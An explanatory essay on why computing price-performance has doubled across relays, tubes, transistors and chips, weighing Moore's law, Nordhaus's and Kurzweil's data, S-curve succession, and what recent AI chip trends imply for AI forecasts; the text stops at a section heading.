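# Why computing has kept doubling across changing hardware, and what the missing explanation means for AI forecasts

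## What is doubling, and why it is puzzling

The price-performance of computing hardware, meaning the number of computations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, has doubled about every one to two years since the 1940s. Over the same period, engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, then to chips that hold many transistors. Economists, engineers and computer scientists have proposed several causes for the improvement but have not agreed on one.

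The best-known part of this history is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the name for the whole trend, but Gordon Moore's claim was narrower.

### Moore's two statements

In 1965 Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Integrated circuits, which put transistors, resistors and other components on a single piece of semiconductor, were only a few years old. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the semiconductor and its package over more of them, so the cost per component falls at first. Past some point too many chips are defective, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest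 at about 50 components per chip.

That optimum had been roughly doubling each year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. Ten doublings from about 2<sup>6</sup> (64) components in 1965 gave him about 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) in 1975. The evidence was thin, since his internal draft rested on a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He did check that the components would fit. At the tolerances manufacturers already worked to, 65,000 would fill about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were usually an inch or more across.

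The forecast came close. Ten years later Moore (1975), by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Yearly doubling from a single transistor in 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase by 1975. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", which was largely a matter of using more of the chip's surface for components and less for isolation and wiring.

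Moore thought this last source was nearly used up, with perhaps another factor of four to come. The other two sources alone had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. He projected that the trend would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s, and this version became Moore's law. The law's growth rate had therefore halved within ten years of its first statement, which is one reason Mollick (2006) found it odd that people described the law as "the only stable ruler" for companies in a changing industry.

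A doubling time of 18 months is also attributed to Moore, who denied giving that figure. "I never said 18 months," he said in a remark reprinted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. He traced it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reasoned that if the number of components doubled every two years and transistors also got faster, computer performance would double every 18 months.

### Component counts and price-performance

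House was talking about performance, not the number of components. People confuse the two because the term "Moore's law" is now used so broadly. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* describes people using it for the number of transistors on a chip, for the growth of computing power at falling cost, and for the idea that technology in general is accelerating. Moore remarked that it had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on the right sort of graph paper. The broadest use matters for AI because the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil both took Moore's law as a template for thinking about technological progress in general, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts.

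In its original sense, the law applies only to chips, so it covers nothing before 1959. The claim about price-performance covers a much longer period. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected price and performance figures for 253 devices, starting with arithmetic by hand, and found that the cost of a computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion by 2006. Rapid improvement began around 1945, about fifteen years before the first chips.

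Computing performance per dollar can also rise quickly while growth in transistor density slows. According to Soft Machines, density growth has slowed markedly since 2020. Yet Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Part of the difference comes from changes that have little to do with smaller transistors. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, Soft Machines attributes much of the improvement over earlier generations to more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic on them. So a complete theory of why transistors shrink would still leave some of the rise in performance per dollar unexplained.

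### Exponential growth and how to measure it

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. A quantity that gains the same *amount* each year takes longer and longer to double. Small differences in doubling time add up quickly. Over twenty years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1,024, while one that doubles every year grows by a factor of about a million.

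Charts of such growth nearly always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A straight line therefore means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. A steeper line means faster growth, and a slowdown bends the line towards the horizontal. But growth that was quite uneven from one decade to the next can still look very regular on such a chart. Nordhaus's chart of computing power, for example, spans fifteen powers of ten, so a machine twice as fast as the trend sits only about 2% of the chart's height above the line.

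Economists often state the pace as a logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. A quantity that starts at *x*<sub>0</sub> and grows at logarithmic rate *g* equals *x*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gt*</sup> after *t* years. It has doubled when *e*<sup>*gt*</sup> = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.693 / *g*. A logarithmic rate of 46% a year therefore means a doubling every 0.693 / 0.46 = 1.5 years. Nordhaus gives this conversion for the 18-month version of Moore's law, which he, like many people, credits to Moore.

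Logarithmic rates are easy to misread as ordinary percentages. A logarithmic rate of 46% multiplies a quantity by *e*<sup>0.46</sup>, about 1.58, each year, so the ordinary yearly increase is 58%. Epoch AI's 49% for AI chips is an ordinary percentage, equivalent to a logarithmic rate of about 40% and a doubling time of 1.7 years, so the "49%" trend is slower than the "46%" one. Nordhaus prefers logarithmic rates because ordinary percentages are awkward when growth is this fast. For example, doubling in a year is a 100% rise and halving is only a 50% fall, but their logarithmic rates are equal in size, at 0.693 and −0.693.

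### Seven hardware technologies

All digital computers work by manipulating on/off signals, according to the Computer History Museum's *Digital Logic*. Engineers have found many physical ways to produce those signals. Nordhaus sorts the devices in his data into seven stages. The date ranges below cover only the devices he studied, which is why some are so short and why they overlap.

| Hardware technology | Dates in Nordhaus | What does the work |
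|---|---|---|
| Manual | up to around 1900 | A person with pencil and paper |
| Mechanical | about 1623 to 1945 | Gears, wheels, rods or sliding plates |
| Electromechanical | 1902 to 1950 | Mechanical parts with electric power |
| Relay | 1939 to 1944 | A mechanical switch that an electromagnet opens and closes |
| Vacuum tube | 1942 to 1961 | A stream of electrons crossing a vacuum, under the control of a charged grid |
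| Transistor | 1956 to 1979 | A current inside a solid semiconductor |
| Microprocessor | 1971 onward | Many transistors on one chip, forming a whole processor |

These devices share little beyond the logic of the switch. In a relay, a magnet must move a piece of metal, and the time this takes limits the machine's speed. IBM's Harvard Mark I of 1944 contained 3,500 relays, according to the Computer History Museum's *Digital Machines*. A vacuum tube has no moving parts. A hot filament gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a grid controls how many cross the tube. Tubes were much faster than relays, though Coastal Carolina University's *Switches and Gates* notes that they were prone to burning out, and the ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer of the 1940s, had more than 17,000 of them. A transistor needs no filament or vacuum.

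The doubling is puzzling because it continued when the hardware changed. Learning to make a relay's contacts move faster does not help an engineer improve a vacuum tube, and knowing how to make a longer-lasting filament is of no use for transistors. Moore could attribute the progress of chips to larger area, finer lines and tighter packing, but none of these has an obvious counterpart in a relay computer. An explanation specific to silicon may be right about silicon, but it cannot explain why computing was already improving quickly in 1950.

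The puzzle is easy to overstate, however. The large changes in the hardware's physics all came early. Relays, tubes and transistors appear in Nordhaus's data within about seventeen years of one another, and every later machine in his series runs on transistors. Someone could reasonably argue that a cause specific to silicon explains most of the years of fast growth, and that growth in the 1940s and early 1950s had other causes. That view requires a coincidence, because unrelated causes would have had to produce fast growth one after another without a long gap. The more similar the growth rates were, the bigger the coincidence would be.

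Even within the silicon era, the steadiness lacks an agreed explanation. In *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*, a Scientific American article for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's article, the computer scientist Peter Denning said the law might be self-fulfilling because chip companies had adopted it as an objective. But it was not clear to him why this should produce a constant doubling every couple of years rather than some other rate or a series of spurts. "Science has mysteries, and in some ways this is one of those mysteries," he said. Calvin Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out in the same article that if anyone could have gone faster, someone would have. That is a fair reason to think the industry was moving about as fast as it could, but it does not explain why the fastest possible rate was nearly the same percentage year after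 year.

The missing explanation is not unique to computing. The costs of many technologies fall along regular curves. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) found no existing theory that explained these curves, or why some are steady and others erratic, and proposed its own.

### What drives the improvement

Much of the disagreement is about the driver, the variable that improvement actually depends on. The main candidates are calendar time, cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) and research effort (the people, money and computing that go into improving a technology). Time differs from the other two because the passing of years does not itself improve a chip. Calling time the driver therefore means claiming that some underlying process runs at its own steady pace, regardless of sales or research budgets.

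These candidates are hard to separate using past data because they all rose together. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of a device by 20%, and that cumulative production doubles every year. Cost then falls by 20% a year, and it fits a perfect exponential when plotted against time and an equally perfect relationship when plotted against production. More data of the same kind cannot show which is the cause. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) states that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent for as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. Their predictions differ only when that growth changes. When production stalls, cost should nearly stop falling if production drives it, but keep falling at the same rate if time does.

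The same paper leans towards time, rather than effort, as the driver. It reports that many kinds of technology improve exponentially, each at its own rate, and cites earlier work that found exponential improvement even where the number of patents was not growing exponentially. This evidence against effort is suggestive at best, because patent counts are a crude measure of the effort put into a technology.

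The doubling matters to AI forecasters because hardware is one of the factors they multiply together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) combines a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, which it traces back six decades, with growth in spending and in the efficiency of algorithms to estimate that effective computing power for AI grows roughly tenfold a year. The hardware factor could stay at 1.5, fall when spending levels off, or rise once AI systems do the research, depending on what has been driving it.

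## How steady the doubling has really been

Computing has become much cheaper in every decade since 1945, but not at a constant rate. In Nordhaus's long cost series, the doubling time after 1945 ranges from under one year to more than three. Before 1945 there was hardly any doubling.

### Nordhaus's long series

No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus used different measures for different periods and joined the results. Nearly every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add, and for these he used the time an addition took. For machines from the war to about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the research organisation RAND, which combines word length (how many digits a machine handles at once), memory, calculating time, and input and output time. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers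 time. One unit on the joined scale is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty.

Errors could build up along such a chain. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by direct timing and 410 billion times on the joined scale, which is very close for a comparison over that range. Benchmarks agree less well over short periods. When Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 PCs over eleven months, performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 38% a year on one and 24% on the other.

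He calculated the cost per computation by spreading each machine's price over its working life, adding estimated running costs and correcting for inflation. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of cost for 235 observations, letting the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after. The table shows his rates as doubling times.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time of computations per dollar |
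|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945 to 1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| From 1995 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The 115-year doubling time is very uncertain. The standard error on the early growth rate is 1.0 percentage point, larger than the rate itself, so Nordhaus could not distinguish the rate from zero. The early data are also poor. He found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates of an early machine's speed could differ by a factor of three.

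Still, errors of that size could not hide decades of rapid doubling. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. He also recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five rounds. A separate statistical test found that the most likely date of the break was 1944, though it could not distinguish that year from the years on either side.

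Growth after the break was uneven. At the rates in the table, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 9 between 1975 and 1985 and about 1,700 over the next ten years. The change of slope in 1985 is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The changes in 1955, 1965 and 1995 are small enough to be noise, and the slowdown in 1975 is borderline. Nordhaus could not work out exactly when or why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

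### Kurzweil's smoother curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, found a different pattern in 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He plotted their speed per $1,000, corrected for inflation, on a logarithmic scale, and the points curved upwards. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially, and he attributed it to each generation of technology helping to build the next.

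The two men roughly agree about the years after 1950 but disagree about the earlier ones. A doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would multiply speed per dollar by about 10,000, while Nordhaus's rates imply a factor of about 12.

Part of the difference comes from where Kurzweil's first period ends. If Nordhaus's rates are exactly right, the average doubling time is 115 years from 1910 to 1945, about 11 years from 1910 to 1950, and under seven years from 1910 to 1955. The average drops because growth was fast after 1945, so a period that ends in 1950 can look like four decades of moderate progress when nearly all the progress came in the last five years.

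The choice of machines probably accounts for much of the remaining gap between 11 years and three. Kurzweil describes his 49 machines as famous, and machines often become famous by outperforming their rivals, so his curve likely follows the top performers, whereas Nordhaus's regression runs through the middle of the field. The treatment of costs also matters. Nordhaus's median machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as his median machine of 1900 to 1939, but each computation was only about 3.6 times cheaper, because the new machines cost so much to buy and run. Small changes in which 1940s machines are included, or in how their costs are counted, can therefore change the early trend a lot.

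Kurzweil also gives no separate rate for the years between 1966 and when he wrote, a period that includes the slowest postwar decade in Nordhaus's estimates.

This disagreement affects how much there is to explain. If Kurzweil is right, improvement was already fast with mechanical calculators, and a theory has to cover every hardware technology since about 1900. If Nordhaus is right, the trend excludes mechanical and electromechanical machines and began around the time of the relay and vacuum-tube computers, so it has continued through fewer changes of hardware. Nordhaus's evidence seems stronger in that he used more machines and tested for the break, but his data are weakest for the years in dispute.

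### Is the curve an exponential?

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the shape of the curve using data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006 on storing, transmitting and computing with information. Koh and Magee measured each function both with and without its cost in dollars, which gives six series, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. All six are record series, so a device appears only if it beat everything before it.

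Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. Nagy and colleagues found that two assumptions behind those fits failed. The trends were not straight, and the errors were not independent, since a device above the trend tended to have neighbours above it too. They therefore allowed for correlated errors and fitted a more flexible curve for performance *y* at time *t*:

*y*(*t*) = [1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*)]<sup>1/*λ*</sup>

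*α* and *β* set the level and pace, and *λ* sets the shape. As *λ* approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When *λ* is negative, growth is superexponential (faster than exponential), and the doubling time shrinks each year by 0.693 times the size of *λ*. With *λ* = −0.1, the doubling time would shorten by about 25 days every year, and a doubling time of two years would reach zero in 29 years. At that point the formula gives infinite performance, so real growth has to diverge from the curve before then. Nagy and colleagues call this form hyperbolic.

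They found that *λ* was negative by a statistically significant amount in all six series, so they rejected the simple exponential in every one. They then compared the hyperbolic curve with Kurzweil's double exponential and a "piecewise" exponential, made of two exponentials with different rates that meet at whatever date fits best, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Compared with the hyperbolic curve, the piecewise one scored slightly better on five of the six series and the double exponential slightly worse on four. These differences were too small to establish which curve should replace the simple exponential. All three nearly coincide over the years with data but diverge wildly when extended into the future.

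A curve of each kind fits about equally well, so the test does not distinguish Kurzweil's gradual acceleration from Nordhaus's sudden break. Nagy and colleagues did not regard their best-fitting break dates as technological revolutions. They also expected the piecewise curve to forecast poorly, because someone who accepts two trends has no reason to rule out a third.

Their rejection of a single exponential over the whole period leaves open whether the doubling time has been constant since 1945, because a series that was nearly flat until 1945 and perfectly exponential afterwards would also fail the test. Nordhaus's finding of a sharp change in 1985 is more direct evidence that it has not been constant. The six series are also not six independent tests, since each function appears twice.

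### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi made a bolder objection in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), arguing that chips had never followed an exponential and that Moore's law "never was valid." He plotted the transistor counts of Intel's microprocessors from the company's own reference guide. In the first decade, from 1971, the count doubled about every 22 months, though very irregularly. After the 80386 chips of the 1980s, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it was about 54 months.

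The count then jumped, partly because Intel began to put fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, and memory packs transistors much more densely than processing circuits do. When Intel did this to its Celeron processor in 1998, the number of transistors went from 7.5 million to 19 million within a few months. The first and last counts, taken alone, match Moore's law almost exactly. The count rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is about 14 doublings in 29 years, or one every two years.

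Tuomi doubted that even Moore's first forecast, of 65,000 components for 1975, had succeeded. The newest chip in Moore's 1975 chart was a 16,384-bit memory device, which Moore plotted at about 32,000 components. Intel sold it for only a few months before discontinuing it. By Moore's own plot, the forecast was too high by a factor of two after ten years, which is still good by most standards.

Tuomi collected studies of computer prices that adjusted for quality, and concluded that around 1990 one could have argued that prices were falling 20 to 30% a year. He converted these rates to halving times of 45 and 32 months, but a price that falls 20% a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls 30% halves in about 23. His main point still holds, because both times are longer than the commonly quoted 18 months.

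Kurzweil replied with two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran 250,000 instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The other, bought recently for $2,000, ran a billion per second. If Tuomi were correct, he wrote, these machines "never really existed". The comparison implies that speed per dollar rose at least four million-fold, or about 22 doublings in roughly 35 years.

This is a good answer to someone who denies that progress was enormous, which Tuomi did not do. As Lila Rieber and a co-author point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely. Comparing two machines gives an average growth rate but cannot show that the rate was constant, because an exponential curve can pass through any two points. Tuomi was right on the narrow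 question of whether the rate was constant. A theory of the doubling therefore has to explain why growth stayed so fast for so long, but it need not predict a fixed doubling time. One that does must also account for the growth rates from 1975 to 1995.

### How charts flatter the trend

A logarithmic axis makes large misses look small. When Tuomi fitted one exponential to Intel's published transistor counts, the Pentium II of 1997 fell about five million transistors below the line, a gap equal to some 70% of its actual count. On a logarithmic chart from 2,250 to 42 million transistors, that gap is about 5% of the height.

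The person drawing the chart can also choose which date to use for each chip. Manufacturers first sold 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi thought the number shipped could equally justify dating them to 1983. If capacity doubles every two years, a seven-year difference corresponds to a factor of about 11 in capacity. Tuomi noted that most charts of Moore's law do not specify which date they use. A chart maker who places each chip wherever it looks most natural can straighten the line without meaning to.

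Record series are biased because a record can never fall. If prices rise and buyers get less for their money, the series gains no new points until a machine beats the old record, so a line drawn through the points hides the decline. Nagy and colleagues had a sensible reason to use records anyway, since historical data are full of gaps and the best machine of each period is easier to find than a fair sample of all machines. But a record series tracks only the best machines, and progress may have been less steady for the typical buyer.

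The choice of what to measure can matter even more. According to Nordhaus, the official US price index for computers fell at a logarithmic rate of 23% a year relative to general prices between 1969 and 2004, or by half every three years. His own measure, the cost of computing power, halved about every 1.4 years over nearly the same period. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. Nordhaus gives two main reasons for the gap. The official index tracked the prices of a computer's parts and features instead of its speed at set tasks, and computers had come to do much more than compute. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell PC contained a processor worth $218, and the rest of the price covered things like the disk drive, ports, software and assembly.

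Charts for AI involve similar choices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, but includes only those that developers used to train major models. Leaving out the others probably makes performance per dollar look higher and may make the trend look smoother. The chart also measures every chip at 32-bit precision, which keeps the comparison consistent but can understate what AI developers gain, because newer chips often run faster at lower precision.

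### Parts of the computer that slowed

Some measures of computer performance improved quickly for decades and then largely stopped improving. The clearest case is clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. While transistors were shrinking, a chip's power use depended on its area, not its number of transistors, a relationship called Dennard scaling. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, say this ended around 2004. After that, limits on power and heat kept clock speeds roughly flat, and manufacturers instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Transistor counts kept rising, but programs that could use only one core gained much less than before.

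Progress in DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, slowed more gradually. For about twenty years manufacturers brought out a chip with four times the capacity every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Rieber and the co-author cite a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which reports that doubling took two years from 1998 and that capacity doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory, fell very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

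The cost of hard disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat.

In *Trends in Computing (2011)*, Blok tracked how much computing an ordinary buyer could get per dollar, using prices advertised each month in local Canadian shops. He kept the figures up to date until January 2021. His final estimates, which give most weight to the previous 18 months or so, showed memory per dollar doubling every 53 months, give or take 19. Performance per dollar for a motherboard with its processor was flat, and disk capacity per dollar was falling. The processor figures may be too pessimistic, because he assigned a single speed factor to all Intel Core i7 chips and would have missed improvements between their generations.

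Some of the largest movements in Blok's data had little to do with engineering. Memory per dollar was almost flat until November 1995 and then rose sharply, which he attributes to the end of a monopoly on memory modules. He blames a large setback at the end of 2001 on price fixing. Prices reflect markets as well as technology, so an economist could reasonably exclude such episodes when estimating how fast engineers were improving memory.

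None of these slowdowns immediately ended the growth of computing per dollar. Rieber and a co-author extended Koh and Magee's data with later processors and found that instructions per second per dollar were still growing exponentially some years after clock speeds had stalled. The growth continued, at least for a time, because designers found gains elsewhere.

### From 2000 to 2026

The record since 2000 depends heavily on the type of chip. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. They matched scores on standard benchmarks to the chips' release prices, and did a similar calculation for GPUs with data from the research group Epoch AI. Their published rates are easy to misread because they use base-10 logarithms, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by the rate, instead of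 the 0.693 used with natural logarithms. Their rate for GPUs after 2015 is about 8% a year, which means a doubling time of 3.7 years. Reading that rate as an ordinary percentage would suggest more than eight years.

| Period | Doubling time, CPUs | Doubling time, GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | 1.5 years | no data |
| 2005 to 2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015 to 2022 | about 21 years | 3.7 years |

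The 21-year doubling time for CPUs is an average of four benchmarks with very different results, so it is weak evidence that the trend has ended. On the two that measure how many tasks a machine can handle at once, computing per dollar still doubled in about six or seven years. On one that measures the time for a single task with decimal numbers, the cost of computing rose. The average is also statistically uncertain, and doubling times as short as 12 years or as long as 90 would fit the data. Even the more favourable benchmarks, though, show a clear slowdown from the early 2000s. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for high-performance computing may have raised prices, and that pandemic shortages may have made the slowdown worse.

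How much this matters depends on how much computing people do on each kind of chip. Coyle and Hampton had no good data on that, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs made up 1% of use in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, the combined doubling time for 2015 to 2022 is about 16 years. If the share grew by 30% a year, it is 3.6 years. The second figure is slightly shorter than the doubling time for GPUs alone because, when buyers move to chips that provide cheaper computing, the average cost can fall faster than the cost on either kind of chip.

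The newest figures for AI chips show the same effect. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, so the chips that buyers spend most on count most. By this measure, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%, or doubling times between 1.4 and 2.3 years. But growth was about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Chips sold in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar on average than those sold in 2023, while the gain from 2024 to 2025 was 91%. Because the three-year average includes one large change of generation, it is a poor guide to growth over the next three years.

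A longer comparison gives nearly the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. That is 37 times the performance per dollar in about nine years, or a doubling roughly every 1.7 years. As with Kurzweil's two computers, this comparison gives only the average pace, not how steady it was.

The level of Epoch AI's series warrants some caution. The series uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach, and mostly one price per type of chip. It values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. These choices need not distort the growth rate much unless the mix of suppliers or the margins change. Joining this series to Coyle and Hampton's would not show that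 progress sped up after 2022, because the two use different chips, weights and measures of performance.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still lists 49% a year. The sales data behind that figure stop at the end of 2025, so it does not reflect chip prices in 2026, when demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce and raised the prices of phones and computers.

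The memory shortage resembles the disk shortage of 2011, except that a surge in demand caused it rather than the loss of factories to floods. Memory may become cheap again once manufacturers build more capacity, but the disk market is a discouraging precedent. Blok found that storage per dollar was still falling more than nine years after the floods.

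## A series of technologies, each replacing the last

One explanation for the long run of improvement is that each technology improves quickly for a while, then levels off as it runs out of possibilities, and a newer one takes over. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this idea. It explains quite well why progress can continue when one technology levels off, but it has trouble explaining why progress should keep to any particular rate.

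### How one technology levels off

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens near a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic equation, which *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023) fits to patent counts:

*y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*t* − *a*)/*b*</sup>)

*K* is the ceiling, *a* is the date at which *y* reaches half of it, and *b* sets how long the climb takes. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4*b* years. Long before the halfway date, *y* grows almost exactly exponentially, at a logarithmic rate of 1/*b*. The rate then falls linearly as *y* rises toward *K*, reaching half its initial value at the halfway date.

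On a logarithmic axis, an S-curve begins as a straight line and flattens near its ceiling. The start looks slow on an ordinary axis only because a constant percentage of a small quantity is a small amount. Early data therefore reveal very little about where the ceiling is, and *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* warns that estimates of it can be unstable for young technologies. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) forecast the number of accelerators up to 2050 by drawing a curve for each of four assumed ceilings instead of estimating one.

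There is good reason to expect the number of people who use a technology to follow an S-curve. If each user wins over new users at a steady rate, the number grows exponentially until few people are left to win over, which gives the logistic equation exactly. The argument for S-curves in performance is looser. As Sood, James and colleagues (2012) summarise it in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, engineers first have to solve basic problems, then success attracts researchers and money, and finally the technology reaches limits of size or complexity, or firms start to invest elsewhere. This is plausible, but it does not imply any particular formula. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential can pass for S-curves. One of its examples is photolithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, where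 an apparent flattening did not last.

### Adding the curves together

Suppose three technologies have performance ceilings of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, and reach half those ceilings in years 10, 20 and 30. Let *b* be 1.5 years, so that each technology's performance doubles about once a year at first.

| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 13 | 2 | 64 |
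| 15 | 97 | 344 | 45 | 486 |
| 20 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,270 | 6,370 |
| 25 | 100 | 9,660 | 34,400 | 44,200 |
| 30 | 100 | 9,990 | 500,000 | 510,000 |

The total grows about a hundredfold per decade, doubling every 1.5 years. The rate varies, with 7.6-fold growth in the first five years of the table and 13-fold in the next five. But on a logarithmic chart of the whole table, the total in year 15 is only about 3% of the chart's height below a straight line, and most people would call that exponential growth. After year 30, with no fourth technology, the total never quite doubles again.

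The long-run growth rate depends on the ratio *R* of each ceiling to the one before it and the number of years *D* between one halfway date and the next. The logarithmic rate is ln *R* / *D*, which here is 4.6 / 10, or 46% a year. The doubling time rises to three years if the technologies arrive 20 years apart instead of ten, or if each ceiling is ten times the last instead of a hundred times. The longer gaps produce long flat stretches in the curve, while with the closer ceilings growth slows and speeds up but never stops.

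The formula does not include *b*, the speed at which each technology climbs. As long as each new technology starts out behind the one it replaces, *b* affects only how bumpy the line is. In Kurzweil's version, as *Making AI Inevitable* describes it, each S-curve is steeper than the one before, but steeper curves alone would not make the trend accelerate. The leaps between ceilings would have to grow, or the gaps between technologies would have to shrink.

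The doubling time stays constant only if larger improvements take proportionally longer to arrive. I know of no reason in physics or economics why they should.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that stacked logistic curves should produce fluctuations that look almost random around the larger trend, because innovations differ in size and in how fast they spread. The uneven growth rates since 1945 fit that pattern better than they fit a fixed doubling time.

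### The case for succession

Kurzweil argues that new computing technologies arrive when they are needed. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he replies to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had asked whether Kurzweil chose data points to fit his curves. Kurzweil writes that the pressure to find a new technology increases as the limits of the old one become apparent. He gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers kept shrinking until they could no longer make them smaller and maintain the vacuum, and then transistors came along.

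Kurzweil also argues that there are usually plenty of candidates for the next technology. In 2001 he listed three-dimensional silicon chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing, among others. A forecaster who accepts this argument doesn't need to know which candidate will succeed. If ten candidates each had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption of independence, because every candidate has to beat silicon on price and work when mass-produced, so one obstacle could defeat most of them.

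In business strategists' version of this explanation, firms control the timing. A firm that waits until its technology's growth slows loses to one that has already switched, so firms try to switch to the next technology before the current one is halfway to its ceiling. Andy Grove of Intel treated a newcomer that did a job ten times better as the signal to switch. If firms switch early enough, the industry never goes through the slow part of any curve. At 10% of its ceiling, for example, a technology on a logistic curve still has 90% of its initial percentage growth rate.

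Switching to a new technology while the old one is still improving fast would explain a smooth trend better than pressure alone does. But long-run growth would then roughly equal the early growth rate of each technology, and it would still be unclear why relays, tubes and transistors had similar early rates. Switching early also requires a successor that is already competitive, and firms cannot simply decide to have one.

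Firms often misjudge when to switch, too. According to Sood and colleagues, Sony kept investing in cathode-ray monitors after liquid-crystal displays first overtook them in 1996. Cathode-ray monitors regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Samsung had backed liquid crystal and became the largest maker of liquid-crystal monitors. Sony's mistake doesn't count against the theory, which requires only that some firm switch to the new technology.

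A similar pattern appears outside computing, in particle accelerators. Physicists chart the energy of accelerators over time on a Livingston plot. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* attributes the rise in energy mainly to a succession of new technologies, and less to improvements in existing machines.

### Succession against the record

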